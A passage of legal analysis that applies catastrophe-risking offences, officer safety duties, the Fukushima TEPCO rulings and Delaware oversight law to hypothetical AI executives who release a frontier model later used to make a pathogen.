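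Prosecutors in Pennsylvania have used the same offence against a man whose dropped cigarette started a disastrous fire. They have also used it against defendants who poured hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a public water supply, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985) records. In all these cases the danger was physical, and the defendants were close to it.

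### Whether releasing a model counts

New Jersey's phrase "in any manner" and North Dakota's "by any means" are broad enough to cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Pennsylvania's wording probably is too. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court asked whether the defendants had opened something dangerous to the public for profit, and a developer that releases a model does much the same. Section 3302 also covers people who illegally sell or provide permits to transport hazardous materials, so the legislature meant to include at least some defendants who only supply what another person needs.

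A defence lawyer would argue from that last point that suppliers are covered only where the legislature named them. She could also argue that general words at the end of a list extend only to things like those already on it. Asbell and Karetny made that argument and lost, but a nightclub on a failing pier is much closer to "collapse of building" than a language model is to anything on the list. The Pennsylvania court also gave weight to the hidden cracks, and the release example involves no comparable concealment.

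Maine's statute has a narrower list, which can make prosecution harder. It covers the release of a "bacteria, virus or other biological agent", which describes the killer's weapon exactly. But its closing words, as FindLaw reproduces them, cover only another "force or substance" that is dangerous to life and difficult to confine. A model is hardly a substance, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the chief executive caused the release of the virus, even though the killer carried it out.

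The risking offence is the most promising of the three for a prosecutor because she does not have to prove that the release caused any death. In Pennsylvania and New Jersey, it is enough that the officer recklessly created the risk. The killer's own choice is therefore much less of an obstacle, and the state could act even if no attack took place.

### New York's Corporate Catastrophe Act

A New York bill would create similar offences. State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the penal law* (2026) on 9 February 2026, and Emily Gallagher introduced the Assembly's version three days later. According to the New York State Assembly's *A10210 Summary*, the bill would make it a crime to cause, risk or fail to prevent a catastrophe, with almost the same list of means as Pennsylvania's law, including "any other means". Its sponsors had oil spills and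 climate disasters in mind, but Zhang (2026) reported in *NY bill would allow state to criminally prosecute fossil fuel execs* that it would apply to recklessness in any business.

Public Citizen's *Gallagher and Hinchey Lead New York Lawmakers and Advocates in Push*, a campaign group's statement, describes the bill as the first state law to make executives personally liable for knowingly harming residents. This is an exaggeration, since the older statutes already apply to any "person". The bill matters more as a response to *Warner-Lambert*. If risking a catastrophe had been a crime in New York in 1976, prosecutors could have charged the gum executives without proving what ignited the dust. They would still have had to show that phasing out the powder slowly was a gross departure from reasonable conduct, a question the judges left open.

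Each chamber referred the bill to its criminal law committee. BillTrack50's *NY S09159* (2026) showed the Senate version still in committee in spring 2026. If the bill does not pass before the two-year session ends in December 2026, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Reckless, criminally negligent or neither

The warned chief executive is the only one a jury is likely to find reckless. Her best defence is that the risk was not "substantial", because the warning in the memo was uncertain, whereas the engineer at Pier 34 gave a time for the collapse. Under the New York and New Jersey definitions, a jury can also consider whether the risk was justified and how far she departed from what a reasonable person would do. A small chance of killing many people may well count as substantial when avoiding it would take only five weeks. The main issue in the Fukushima prosecutions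 was also how to judge the risk of a rare disaster from disputed forecasts. She would be harder to convict in Massachusetts, which requires a high likelihood of harm.

New Jersey prosecutors have another option if the state also has a law on testing. A separate statute makes it a second-degree crime to knowingly break a law intended to protect public health and safety and recklessly cause a death. A chief executive who knew that the tests were unfinished would have knowingly broken a testing law, so the prosecutor would still need to prove only recklessness and causation. The penalty could reflect the deaths far better than one under the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

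The chief executive who was misled by her subordinate's report is probably neither reckless nor criminally negligent. Her reliance on the report is hard to call a gross departure from reasonable care unless she had reason to doubt it.

The uninformed chief executive was not reckless in a state that requires awareness of the risk. Massachusetts prosecutors could argue that she knew enough to alert a reasonable person, since she was releasing a frontier model and had heard nothing about pathogen tests. They would compare the missing reporting line to Welansky's "system". But Welansky knew about his exits, and she did not know that warnings were not reaching her, so the memo is more like the faulty wiring that he had no reason to suspect.

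Criminally negligent homicide in New York fits her conduct better, because it covers failing to see a risk. A jury might find that approving such a release without asking what the tests had shown was a gross departure from reasonable care. The prosecutor would also have to satisfy *Warner-Lambert*, and the defence would argue that an executive who never saw the memo knew only of a general danger. The prosecutor could not rely on the catastrophe crimes, because they all require at least recklessness.

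## Workplace safety: four ways to write an officer's duty

Under homicide law, it is only after people have died that a jury decides what a careful executive should have asked. Workplace safety statutes can specify more of this in advance. They range from punishing officers who knew of a violation to requiring officers to look for dangers.

| Law | When an officer is liable | Must she have known? |
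|---|---|---|
| US mine safety law, section 820(c) | She "knowingly authorized, ordered, or carried out" the company's violation | Yes, or had reason to know |
| California Penal Code, section 387 | She knew of a serious concealed danger and did not report it | Yes, or had information that would convince a reasonable person |
| Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, section 37 | The company broke the law with her consent or connivance, or through her neglect | Not for neglect |
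| Australia's model work safety law, section 27 | She did not exercise due diligence to ensure that the company met its safety duties | No |

### Upper Big Branch and the price of a violation

On 5 April 2010, coal dust exploded in the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, killing 29 miners. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, whose chairman and chief executive was Don Blankenship. Federal inspectors had found 549 violations there in 2009. Many involved poor ventilation or build-ups of combustible material, both of which contributed to the explosion.

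Blankenship knew a great deal about these violations. The appeal court's opinion, *United States v. Blankenship* (Wynn, 2017), describes evidence that he received daily reports of them and that a senior safety official warned him how serious they were. He told the manager in charge of the mine that it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines" than to comply. He also had a section of the mine reopened without a legally required airway. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Blankenship recorded his own conversations, and in one he said that the official's written warning would be terrible to hand over in a lawsuit after a fatal accident.

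In November 2014 a grand jury charged him with conspiring to wilfully violate safety standards, conspiring to defraud the regulators, making false statements about safety to the financial regulator, and securities fraud. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that he faced up to 31 years in prison, but only one of those years was for the safety violations. After a six-week trial the jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of everything else. The judge imposed the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

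Blankenship is thought to be the first chief executive of a major American company charged with safety violations after a workplace disaster, according to OnLabor's *Prosecution of Workplace Health and Safety Violations*. Prosecutors did not charge him with causing the explosion.

Prosecutors also did not use the part of the law written for officers. The U.S. Code's *§ 820. Penalties* has two relevant provisions with the same penalties. Section 820(d), the one in the indictment, punishes any "operator" who "willfully" violates a safety standard. An operator can be anyone who "operates, controls, or supervises" a mine, so prosecutors could treat Blankenship himself as one. Section 820(c) applies when the operator is a corporation, and punishes any director, officer or agent who "knowingly authorized, ordered, or carried out" its violation. A finance director who approved a cut to the ventilation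 budget but supervised no mine could be liable only under section 820(c).

On appeal, Blankenship argued that he could not have acted "willfully" unless he knew that he was breaking the law. Judge James Wynn held that reckless disregard for whether a standard would be broken was enough. When Congress replaced the previous mine safety statute in 1977, a court had already read it that way, and Congress had complained that operators found it cheaper to pay penalties than to make mines safe. Coal industry associations warned that this reading would discourage executives from overseeing safety closely. Wynn replied that an operator who closes his eyes to safety rules is also reckless, so staying away would not protect him from liability.

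The recklessness in this offence concerns breaking a safety standard, so prosecutors did not have to show that Blankenship foresaw an explosion, as they might have in a manslaughter case. But the verdict is weak evidence that a jury would convict an executive who was merely reckless. As the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out, the charge was conspiracy, and the judge's separate instructions on conspiracy required jurors to find that he knew his conduct was unlawful. In *United States v. Blankenship* (2021), the Fourth Circuit rejected a second challenge to the conviction, even though prosecutors had improperly withheld documents, some of which showed that inspectors were hostile to him.

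The meaning of "knowingly" in the officer provision comes mostly from disputes over much smaller penalties. In one case, three supervisors at a Pennsylvania mine had sent miners past danger signs and under roof beams that were not yet strapped in place. The commissioners upheld a $400 civil penalty against each supervisor in *MSHA v. BethEnergy Mines* (Backley, Holen and Nelson, 1992). They held that a supervisor acts knowingly if he "had reason to know" of the violation, but that his conduct must be worse than ordinary negligence. All three men knew that the beams were unstrapped, so the case did not show how little information would give a supervisor "reason to know."

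A state law on testing frontier models that copied the officer provision would easily cover the warned chief executive in the release example. It would probably not cover the uninformed one, although she also authorised the release. The commission asks what an officer should have concluded from the information she had, and the uninformed executive had only a date in a launch schedule. A prosecutor might argue that she closed her eyes to the testing rules, but Wynn relied heavily on repeated warnings, from which a jury could infer that an executive did not care, and nobody had warned her.

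### California's duty to report a hidden danger

Section 387 of California's Penal Code requires a manager who learns of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice to report it in writing to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, and warn the employees it threatens. Both are due within 15 days, or immediately if there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. A manager who knowingly fails to do so commits a crime even if nobody is hurt, and can go to prison for up to three years. A court can also fine the company up to $1 million. A manager who removes the danger in time normally does not have to report it.

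Several definitions in the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, would fit an AI developer. A product can be "an intangible good" and includes services, so a model that customers use online should qualify. A manager is someone with management authority whose responsibilities include actual authority over a product's safety or over research and testing. Many chief executives and heads of safety meet that definition. "Actual knowledge" means having information that would convince a reasonable person that the danger exists, so an executive who had read convincing test results could not defend herself by saying she refused to believe them.

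The statute probably still does not cover a general-purpose model that helps someone make a pathogen. It applies only to dangers within the authority of one of twelve listed agencies, and none of them regulates such models. A hidden fault in driving software might fall under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and one in a diagnostic tool under the Food and Drug Administration. The list includes health departments, but they deal with outbreaks rather than the release of software. California could fix this by adding an agency with authority over frontier models to the list.

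Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove that normal or reasonably foreseeable use of the model creates a "substantial probability" of death or serious injury. The memo in the release example warned only that a short test could not rule the danger out. Releasing the model despite that warning might be reckless, but the warning is weak evidence that the danger exists. A legislature that wants to hear about dangers before they are certain would need to set a lower threshold.

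The duty also does little to protect the public. The manager has to warn employees, not customers or strangers, and the statute does not forbid her to keep selling the product afterward. Cal/OSHA refers dangers outside its jurisdiction to other agencies, so protection from those dangers depends on whether one of them can act. Prosecutors generally cannot use the manager's notification against her in a criminal case.

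The uninformed chief executive would not be guilty, because she had no convincing information about the danger. The middle manager who had the memo could be guilty if he had authority over safety or testing and the memo was convincing enough. The rule therefore gives him a good reason to alert the regulator, but it doesn't encourage the chief executive to ask what he knows.

### What neglect adds in Britain

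Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 37* (1974), an officer can be guilty of an offence even if she did not know the facts behind it. When a company has broken British health and safety law, a director, manager or similar officer is guilty of the same offence if the company committed it with her "consent or connivance", or if it was "attributable to any neglect" on her part. *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, explains that consent and connivance both imply that she knew the facts and made a decision based on them. Neglect can also cover an officer who should have known the facts but did not.

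The leading judgment concerned a six-year-old boy who was riding on a forklift truck at a dock and was thrown off when it collided with another. The second truck was carrying a loose reel of newsprint on top of two clamped ones, a practice that prosecutors said was obviously dangerous and common there. They charged the company and its managing director, who chaired its safety committee. The trial judge ruled that prosecutors had to prove the managing director knew about the practice.

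In *Regina v P* (2007), three Court of Appeal judges rejected that requirement. Prosecutors may succeed if the circumstances should have put the director "on enquiry", that is, prompted him to check whether proper safety procedures were in place. An earlier judge, in the case over the Hatfield rail crash, had limited neglect to turning a blind eye to something an officer suspected. The Court of Appeal thought this would leave no difference between neglect and connivance.

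How much an officer must find out depends on her job. The judges adopted a Scottish court's test of whether she failed to take a step that fell within "the functions of the office". In one of HSE's two examples, an appeal court quashed a bookshop manager's convictions because he only ran the premises from day to day and did not decide company policy. In the other, a Scottish council's director of roads was guilty of neglect because he had not written a safety policy for his department as the council had told him to.

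British prosecutors also have an easier task when nobody can explain exactly what went wrong. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a dumper truck overturned and buried its driver under a load of soil. There were no witnesses, and CMS's *R v Chargot* notes that investigators never established the precise cause. The House of Lords still upheld the convictions of two companies and a director, as 9 St John Street Chambers' *Chargot Limited* records. In New York, by contrast, the unexplained spark at the chewing gum factory ended the homicide case against its executives. The outcomes differed because the British offence is exposing people to a risk, whether or not it kills them. Once prosecutors prove the risk, the employer must show that it did everything reasonably practicable to avoid it.

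Section 3 of the Act protects people who do not work for the employer. A prosecutor could argue that it covers the victims of an AI model, although applying it to a software release would be new and the deaths might have happened abroad.

Under a rule like section 37, the uninformed chief executive would face a serious risk of conviction. Approving a frontier model's release is part of her job, and a launch schedule that showed no pathogen test results should have made her ask for them. The missing reporting line resembles the missing safety policy in the roads case. The fact that the company's structure kept the memo from her would not help, since HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* warns that directors cannot avoid a charge of neglect by arranging the business to keep themselves ignorant. Her best defence would be that she had competent managers, that warnings had always reached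 her before, and that nothing about this release looked unusual.

### Australia's duty to find out

Section 37 makes an officer's liability depend on an offence by the company. Section 27 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety law instead gives the officer her own continuing duty to "exercise due diligence" to ensure that the company complies with its safety duties. She can breach this duty before anyone is hurt, and a court can convict her even if it has not convicted the company. Every Australian state except Victoria has adopted the model law, with some variations.

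The law defines due diligence as taking reasonable steps to do six things. A legislature could adapt each of them for executives at AI companies.

| What the officer must take reasonable steps to do | A version for an AI executive |
|---|---|
| Keep her knowledge of health and safety matters up to date | Keep up with how current models could help attackers and with the law on testing them |
| Understand the company's operations and their hazards | Know, before approving a release, which dangers staff tested for and what the tests could not rule out |
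| Ensure that the company has and uses resources and processes to reduce risks | Give the safety team enough time, people and computing power to finish its tests |
| Ensure that the company has processes for receiving, considering and answering reports of hazards | Set up a channel that brings her every unresolved safety warning before a release, and answer each one in writing |
| Ensure that the company has and follows processes for complying with its legal duties | Block any release until a named person has checked it against the law and the company's safety framework |
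| Verify that the company provides and uses these resources and processes | Have people outside the launch team compare reported results with the test records, and send trial warnings up the channel |

The uninformed chief executive clearly failed to do the fourth. Not having a channel for warnings was itself the breach, so the state would not have to argue about whether a date in a launch schedule should have made her suspicious. The breach existed before anyone wrote the memo, so an inspector could have acted months before the release. In *Park*, the food safety case, the Supreme Court also expected officers to set up measures that prevent violations. But section 27 describes those measures and requires only reasonable steps, so an executive who had built a good channel that failed once would have a defence.

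The misled chief executive would also have to show that somebody independent of the launch had checked the reported test results, at least when the danger was this serious. She would not have to repeat the tests herself.

The duty applies only to officers, which in Australia means directors and people who help to make decisions affecting all or a substantial part of the business. In 2012 a truck driver in Canberra was electrocuted when his vehicle touched a power line at a site run by Kenoss Contractors. Prosecutors charged the firm's project manager, Munir al-Hasani, as an officer. In *McKie v Al-Hasani* (2015) the court acquitted him because he managed projects rather than the company. A head of safety whose only part in company decisions is to advise on releases might escape liability for the same reason, so an AI statute should list the positions it covers.

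New Zealand has a similar duty. In 2024 a court there convicted Tony Gibson, the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, a large organisation, of breaching it after a falling container killed a stevedore. The port had rules about staying clear of cranes, but Gibson had not done enough to ensure that the port checked what workers did. An AI executive would be open to the same criticism if staff did not follow the company's written safety framework.

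Like Britain's rule, section 27 depends on a duty that the company owes. The model law requires businesses to protect other people, as well as workers, from risks arising from their work, but it was not written with software in mind. A state adopting the table above would first have to define the duty a developer owes the public.

### Workplace manslaughter in Victoria

Victoria has its own safety statute, which has included a crime of workplace manslaughter since July 2020. Slabe, who says he led the introduction of such offences as a policy adviser in Australia, describes fines for employers in the tens of millions of dollars. He says officers whose negligence causes a death face up to 25 years in prison; Blankenship faced at most one year for breaking mine safety standards.

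But the crime requires criminal negligence. The officer must have fallen far short of the care a reasonable person would have taken, when there was a high risk of death, serious injury or serious illness. Her conduct must also have put the company in breach of a safety duty to the person who died, and caused the death.

The uninformed chief executive might well have fallen far short of reasonable care by running a frontier AI company in which urgent safety warnings could not reach her. But the memo reported an uncertain danger, which prosecutors would struggle to present as a high risk of death. They would also have to show that her failure caused the deaths even though the killer chose to attack, the same obstacle they face in homicide law. The offence would be a better fit for a company whose executives had let a known, severe danger continue than for a first release based on an inconclusive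 test.

The first conviction came in 2024, in a case where the director of a stonemasonry company was driving a forklift when it tipped over and killed a worker. The company pleaded guilty to workplace manslaughter, and the director to a lesser offence. Proving workplace manslaughter against an executive several levels away from the work will be much harder.

### Do these duties make workplaces safer?

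British prosecutors have increasingly used section 37. SHP's *Managers in the firing line* (2012) reported that prosecutions of individuals for health and safety offences had risen 32% since 2008, although the regulator had no specific policy of pursuing individuals. *Prosecutions of directors more than doubled*, a later article by the law firm Birketts, said that prosecutions of directors and managers had more than doubled while those of ordinary employees were falling sharply.

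These figures count charges, not convictions, so they do not show that neglect is easier to prove than knowledge. The change might reflect the regulator's priorities, or that Parliament made prison sentences more widely available in 2008. Penalties can also be very small. After a toddler died at a nursery, a court found the manager guilty of neglect and fined her £2,000, according to the British Safety Council's *Directors in the dock*. Disqualification may worry a senior executive more, since a court can ban a convicted officer from running companies for up to 15 years.

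There is even less evidence about safety itself. British workplaces have become much less deadly since 1974, but heavy industry has shrunk and the same Act changed every employer's duties, so section 37 alone cannot explain the improvement. Slabe concedes that offences like these "rarely produce convictions" and defends them as a way to change how companies behave. He may be right, but an increase in prosecutions cannot prove it. The Massey case supports half of the argument for personal liability, because fines on the company plainly did not deter Blankenship. We can only guess whether he would have acted differently if he had expected to spend a year in prison.

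HSE also warns that poorly judged prosecutions could make senior managers refuse explicit responsibility for safety. That would be a serious problem under section 37, where an officer's guilt depends on the functions of her office and a company can leave those vague. It would be less serious under section 27, because every officer has the duty whatever her job description says. An AI company could still respond by moving release decisions to people who do not count as officers, and the al-Hasani case suggests that this could work.

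## Fukushima: due care against a rare disaster

Australian law requires an officer to take reasonable steps against danger, and British law requires her to follow up signs of it. Neither rule settles what she must do when competent experts disagree about whether the danger is real. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Japanese courts spent years on that question in two cases against executives of the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the executives won both.

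On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The buildings of its first four reactors stood about ten metres above sea level, with the emergency power equipment on their lowest floors. The water cut the power needed to cool the reactors. Three melted down, and hydrogen explosions followed.

### The warning and the second opinion

In July 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published an assessment of earthquake risks off north-eastern Japan. Its experts counted three large tsunami-producing earthquakes near the offshore trench in 400 years, none of them off Fukushima. But the plate boundary had much the same shape all along the trench, so they treated it as one zone and concluded that the next such earthquake could strike anywhere in it. They put the chance of one within 30 years at 20% for the whole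 zone and about 6% for a particular stretch, such as the one off Fukushima.

Other experts had doubts, according to a 2025 Tokyo High Court judgment. Before the Headquarters published its view, disaster officials in the Cabinet Office objected that the evidence was too thin to justify heavy spending on defences, and they had a caveat added to the preface. Japan's society of civil engineers had just issued a method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants, and the method assumed no earthquake source near the trench off Fukushima. The Headquarters later graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D. In 2004 the civil engineers' society asked six seismologists how much weight the official view deserved. Two gave it full weight, two gave it half and two gave it 30%.

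In 2008, while TEPCO was rechecking its plants against new safety guidelines, an affiliate calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, based on the official assessment and the least favourable assumptions. In June, engineers presented this result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. They told him that keeping the water out would take a ten-metre wall on ground already ten metres above sea level. They also said that the official assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but that they could not refute it and the regulator's experts would insist on it.

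Muto decided that summer to ask the civil engineers to study the question first, and then to build whatever defences they found necessary. The reactors kept running. When the tsunami came more than two and a half years later, the plant had no defences designed for a wave above ten metres.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone. In Japan a panel of citizens can overrule them, and in 2015 one did, according to TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*. Court-appointed lawyers took over as prosecutors and in February 2016 indicted Muto, his superior Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, for professional negligence causing death and injury, which carries up to five years in prison. The charges covered 44 people who died because of the evacuation and 13 who were injured in the explosions.

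The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld the other two on 5 March 2025, and they became final six days later, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

The judges asked whether the executives could have foreseen a "realistic possibility" of a wave above ten metres. The strength of warning required depended on what the executives would have had to do in response. The appointed lawyers had not proved that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall or other works in time, so the only precaution left was to shut the plant until the works were done. The High Court considered that a grave step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, so it required a correspondingly strong warning. It found that an assessment with little positive support, which regulators and local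 governments had not fully adopted, was not strong enough.

In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the decision, Maeda (2025) thinks the result was predictable. Japanese courts weigh the value of the activity, the gravity of the possible harm, how foreseeable it was and how much care the public expects. The appointed lawyers had argued that the public expects absolute safety from a nuclear plant. Maeda replies that accepting this argument would leave courts with nothing to weigh, and that vague unease is not enough for a conviction.

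Justice Koichi Kusano agreed that the charge failed, but he suggested a different one. He thought the executives' most urgent duty was to report the 15.7-metre calculation to the government, which could have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. TEPCO reported it only four days before the tsunami. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until TEPCO had complied with such an order, so with an earlier report, the endangered reactors might all have been shut down by March 2011.

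The duty Kusano described requires much less certainty than a shutdown does. He thought only that the official assessment carried too much weight to overlook. He conceded that the government might not have acted promptly, and the regulator's conduct in 2002 gives reason to doubt that it would have. That year the regulator asked TEPCO to work out what the new assessment meant for the plant. A TEPCO employee argued against the request for about forty minutes, and the regulator eventually accepted a promise to cover the matter in longer-term research.

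### The shareholders' case

TEPCO's shareholders sued five former directors on the company's behalf. The duty at issue was owed to the company, as in the American cases about Boeing's board, so any damages would go to TEPCO rather than to evacuees. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five to pay 13.321 trillion yen, about $94 billion according to *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022).

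That court considered the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable and held that this obliged the directors to act, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It also examined whether the buildings could have been made watertight, a cheaper precaution than shutdown. It found that the work would have taken about two years and that companies had already done something similar in parts of Fukushima Daiichi and at other plants, the Asahi Shimbun reported in *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The court did not hold the fifth director liable because his failure to act began only in mid-2010, too late for the work to have been finished before the disaster.

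On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award. It reasoned that a director who foresaw a wave above ten metres would have had to order a shutdown, because the wave could have struck before construction was finished. The warning therefore had to be reliable enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected, including people whose main concern was the electricity supply. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants met about 23% of demand in its area. The judges saw no realistic prospect that construction ordered in 2008 would have been finished by March 2011. They also found that, given what engineers knew before the accident, nobody would have relied on watertight buildings alone against a wave more than five metres above the ground.

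The last finding may be right. In one of the evacuees' lawsuits against the state, a different judge of the same High Court found that even a sea wall built to the estimate of the time would not have prevented the flooding, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*. But the argument about shutdown is hard to accept, because a precaution can be worth taking even if it is inadequate. The High Court in effect required enough evidence to justify the most expensive precaution before the directors had to take any. This allowed them to wait for more proof when the feared disaster was worse.

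Judges have disagreed about the assessment throughout. When the Supreme Court cleared the state of liability in 2022, Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the assessment had made it possible to recognise, more than eight years before the accident, that the plant fell short of the legal standards (quoted in Chuo University, 2024).

The reversal was the latest ruling in the shareholders' case as of March 2026, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. No later ruling had emerged by early December. TEPCO itself must compensate victims whether or not it was negligent. In September 2026, an Osaka court ordered it to pay evacuees about another 90 million yen, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*.

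### The cost-benefit test

American courts sometimes do this weighing with a formula. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. A precaution that would prevent only half the expected loss gets credit for half of P × L.

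For L, we can use the District Court's figure of 13.321 trillion yen, which covers what the accident cost TEPCO but not the deaths. P is much harder to settle. In 2004 TEPCO's affiliate used a still-experimental method to put the yearly chance of a ten-metre wave at slightly under 1 in 100,000. A second analysis, which reached TEPCO only after the accident, put it at slightly under 1 in 10,000. A pessimist could have estimated a higher chance. The official 6% chance of an earthquake over 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. If half of those earthquakes sent a ten-metre wave to the plant, the yearly chance of such a wave would be about 1 in 1,000.

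The burdens here are rough assumptions. A shutdown would mean replacing 60 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year. At an extra 7 yen per kilowatt-hour, towards the low end of the fuel prices presented to the High Court, that would cost 420 billion yen a year. Suppose watertight doors and seals would cost 1 billion yen a year over their lifetime and prevent half the loss.

| Yearly chance of the wave | Expected loss per year | Loss that the doors prevent | Negligent to skip the doors? | Negligent not to shut down? |
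|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 billion yen | 0.07 billion yen | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 billion yen | 0.7 billion yen | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.3 billion yen | 6.7 billion yen | Yes | No |

The hundredfold dispute makes no difference to the shutdown, which on these figures would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance reached about 1 in 30. But it does determine whether the doors were worth their cost. The courts therefore had good reason to demand a strong warning before a shutdown, but that gives little reason to demand one before cheaper measures.

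A director can average the estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. Suppose she thinks there is a 15% chance that 1 in 1,000 is right and an 85% chance that 1 in 100,000 is. The average is about 1 in 6,300, which makes the doors barely worth buying. The higher estimate accounts for most of the average because it is a hundred times larger. To skip the doors, she would have to be fairly confident that the higher estimate was wrong, and finding it unproven would not be enough.

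The test's weakness is that if the possible loss is large enough, even a baseless estimate seems to justify almost any precaution. A court therefore still has to decide which estimates deserve any weight.

### A safety team's estimate as notice

Suppose the memo in the release example had included figures. The team thinks an attack using the model could kill 100,000 people, a loss of $1 trillion at $10 million a life, but its members' estimates of the chance of such an attack range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Five more weeks of testing would cost the company $100 million and have an even chance of finding and fixing the problem. The testing is then worth $500 million on the high estimate and $5 million on the low one. The chief executive would be negligent to refuse it if she should have given the high estimate at least a one-in-five chance of being right.

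Negligence depends on the harm she could have foreseen when she decided, not on the eventual toll. Her lawyers would rather count only the 60 people who died. That would make the loss $600 million, and the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack were at least one in three.

The best reason to count such a disputed estimate as notice of the danger is that rare disasters seldom come with better warning. Even the High Court that cleared TEPCO's directors accepted this for the future. It doubted that science would ever predict such earthquakes precisely, and said that courts should now consider holding directors of nuclear companies to a stricter duty, based on a less specific danger. AI developers also have no record of past AI-assisted pandemics to learn from, so an officer who waits for experts to agree may not act before an attack happens.

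There are also good reasons for caution. People whose job is to warn may shade their estimates upwards. The High Court noticed that the official assessment had settled doubts about where a 1611 earthquake started, partly to keep its warning strong. A large developer's staff will also raise many concerns, and after a disaster somebody will find the one that came true. At a TEPCO meeting in 2009, a manager mentioned that some people expected a wave of about 14 metres. Katsumata was there, and nobody asked the manager to explain. The remark is damning in hindsight, but it was one comment in a long discussion of other repairs. British judges might well have said that it put the directors on enquiry, but the High Court did not hold it against them.

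Asking for a second opinion is also often the right response to a disputed warning. The outside experts and other power companies that TEPCO consulted accepted Muto's plan, and none of them urged him to shut the plant in the meantime. Another Japanese court refused to block the restart of a different plant, saying that directors would not normally breach their duty by restarting reactors "after experts examined safety", according to Kyodo News' *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*.

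On balance, an estimate should count as notice if competent people made it and it describes a specific danger, even if their colleagues disagree. How much an officer must then do should depend on the cost, but she should at least find out what would settle the disagreement, set a deadline for settling it and take cheap precautions until then. Muto did the first of these but made the mistake of leaving the plant unprotected while the study went on.

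The warned chief executive did less than Muto, because she refused the study that might have settled the question. She also had far less to lose by waiting, since she only had to hold back a product that nobody was using yet, while Muto would have had to close a working power station. Under the Japanese courts' reasoning, a much weaker warning should be enough to require a five-week delay, though it might not be enough to make her withdraw a model that hospitals and businesses already relied on. In an American homicide case, she could still argue that the danger was too general to foresee, as the chewing gum executives did in New York.

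The TEPCO rulings would help the uninformed chief executive more. The High Court held that the other directors had no duty to know more about the tsunami risk than Muto, whose job it was. She would argue that she likewise had no duty to know more than her head of safety, though in her company the warning had not reached any senior executive.

A legislature could avoid much of this argument by enacting a version of Kusano's duty. An officer who received a specific estimate of mass-casualty harm from her safety staff would have to send it to a regulator before release, whether or not she believed it. The state would then have to prove only that she received the estimate and did not send it.

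## Boeing and OpenAI: duties owed to the company and its mission

TEPCO's shareholders sued its directors on the company's behalf, and shareholders of an American company can do the same. The rules come from the state where the company is incorporated, which for Boeing, OpenAI and Anthropic is Delaware. After two Boeing airliners crashed and killed 346 people, Boeing's shareholders sued under Delaware's oversight duty and won a large settlement for the company. States usually have no part in such disputes, but a charity controls OpenAI, and two attorneys general used their power over charities to set terms for how it handles safety.

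### Two ways to breach the oversight duty

The duty is usually named after Caremark, a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders blamed the directors for not noticing. In *In re Caremark International* (1996), a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting such problems to them. The state's Supreme Court confirmed the duty ten years later. Directors breach it by having no reporting system for a serious compliance risk or by consciously failing to monitor the one they have, according to the law firm Frantz Ward's guide *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026).

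Either way, the shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. Because bad faith is required, Delaware treats oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, as Petrin notes, although neglecting a safety system looks more like a failure of care. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, another law firm's note, repeats a common description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory" in corporate law.

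*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the claim somewhat easier to bring. Three people died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had seen positive tests for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such results to it. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

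### The 737 MAX

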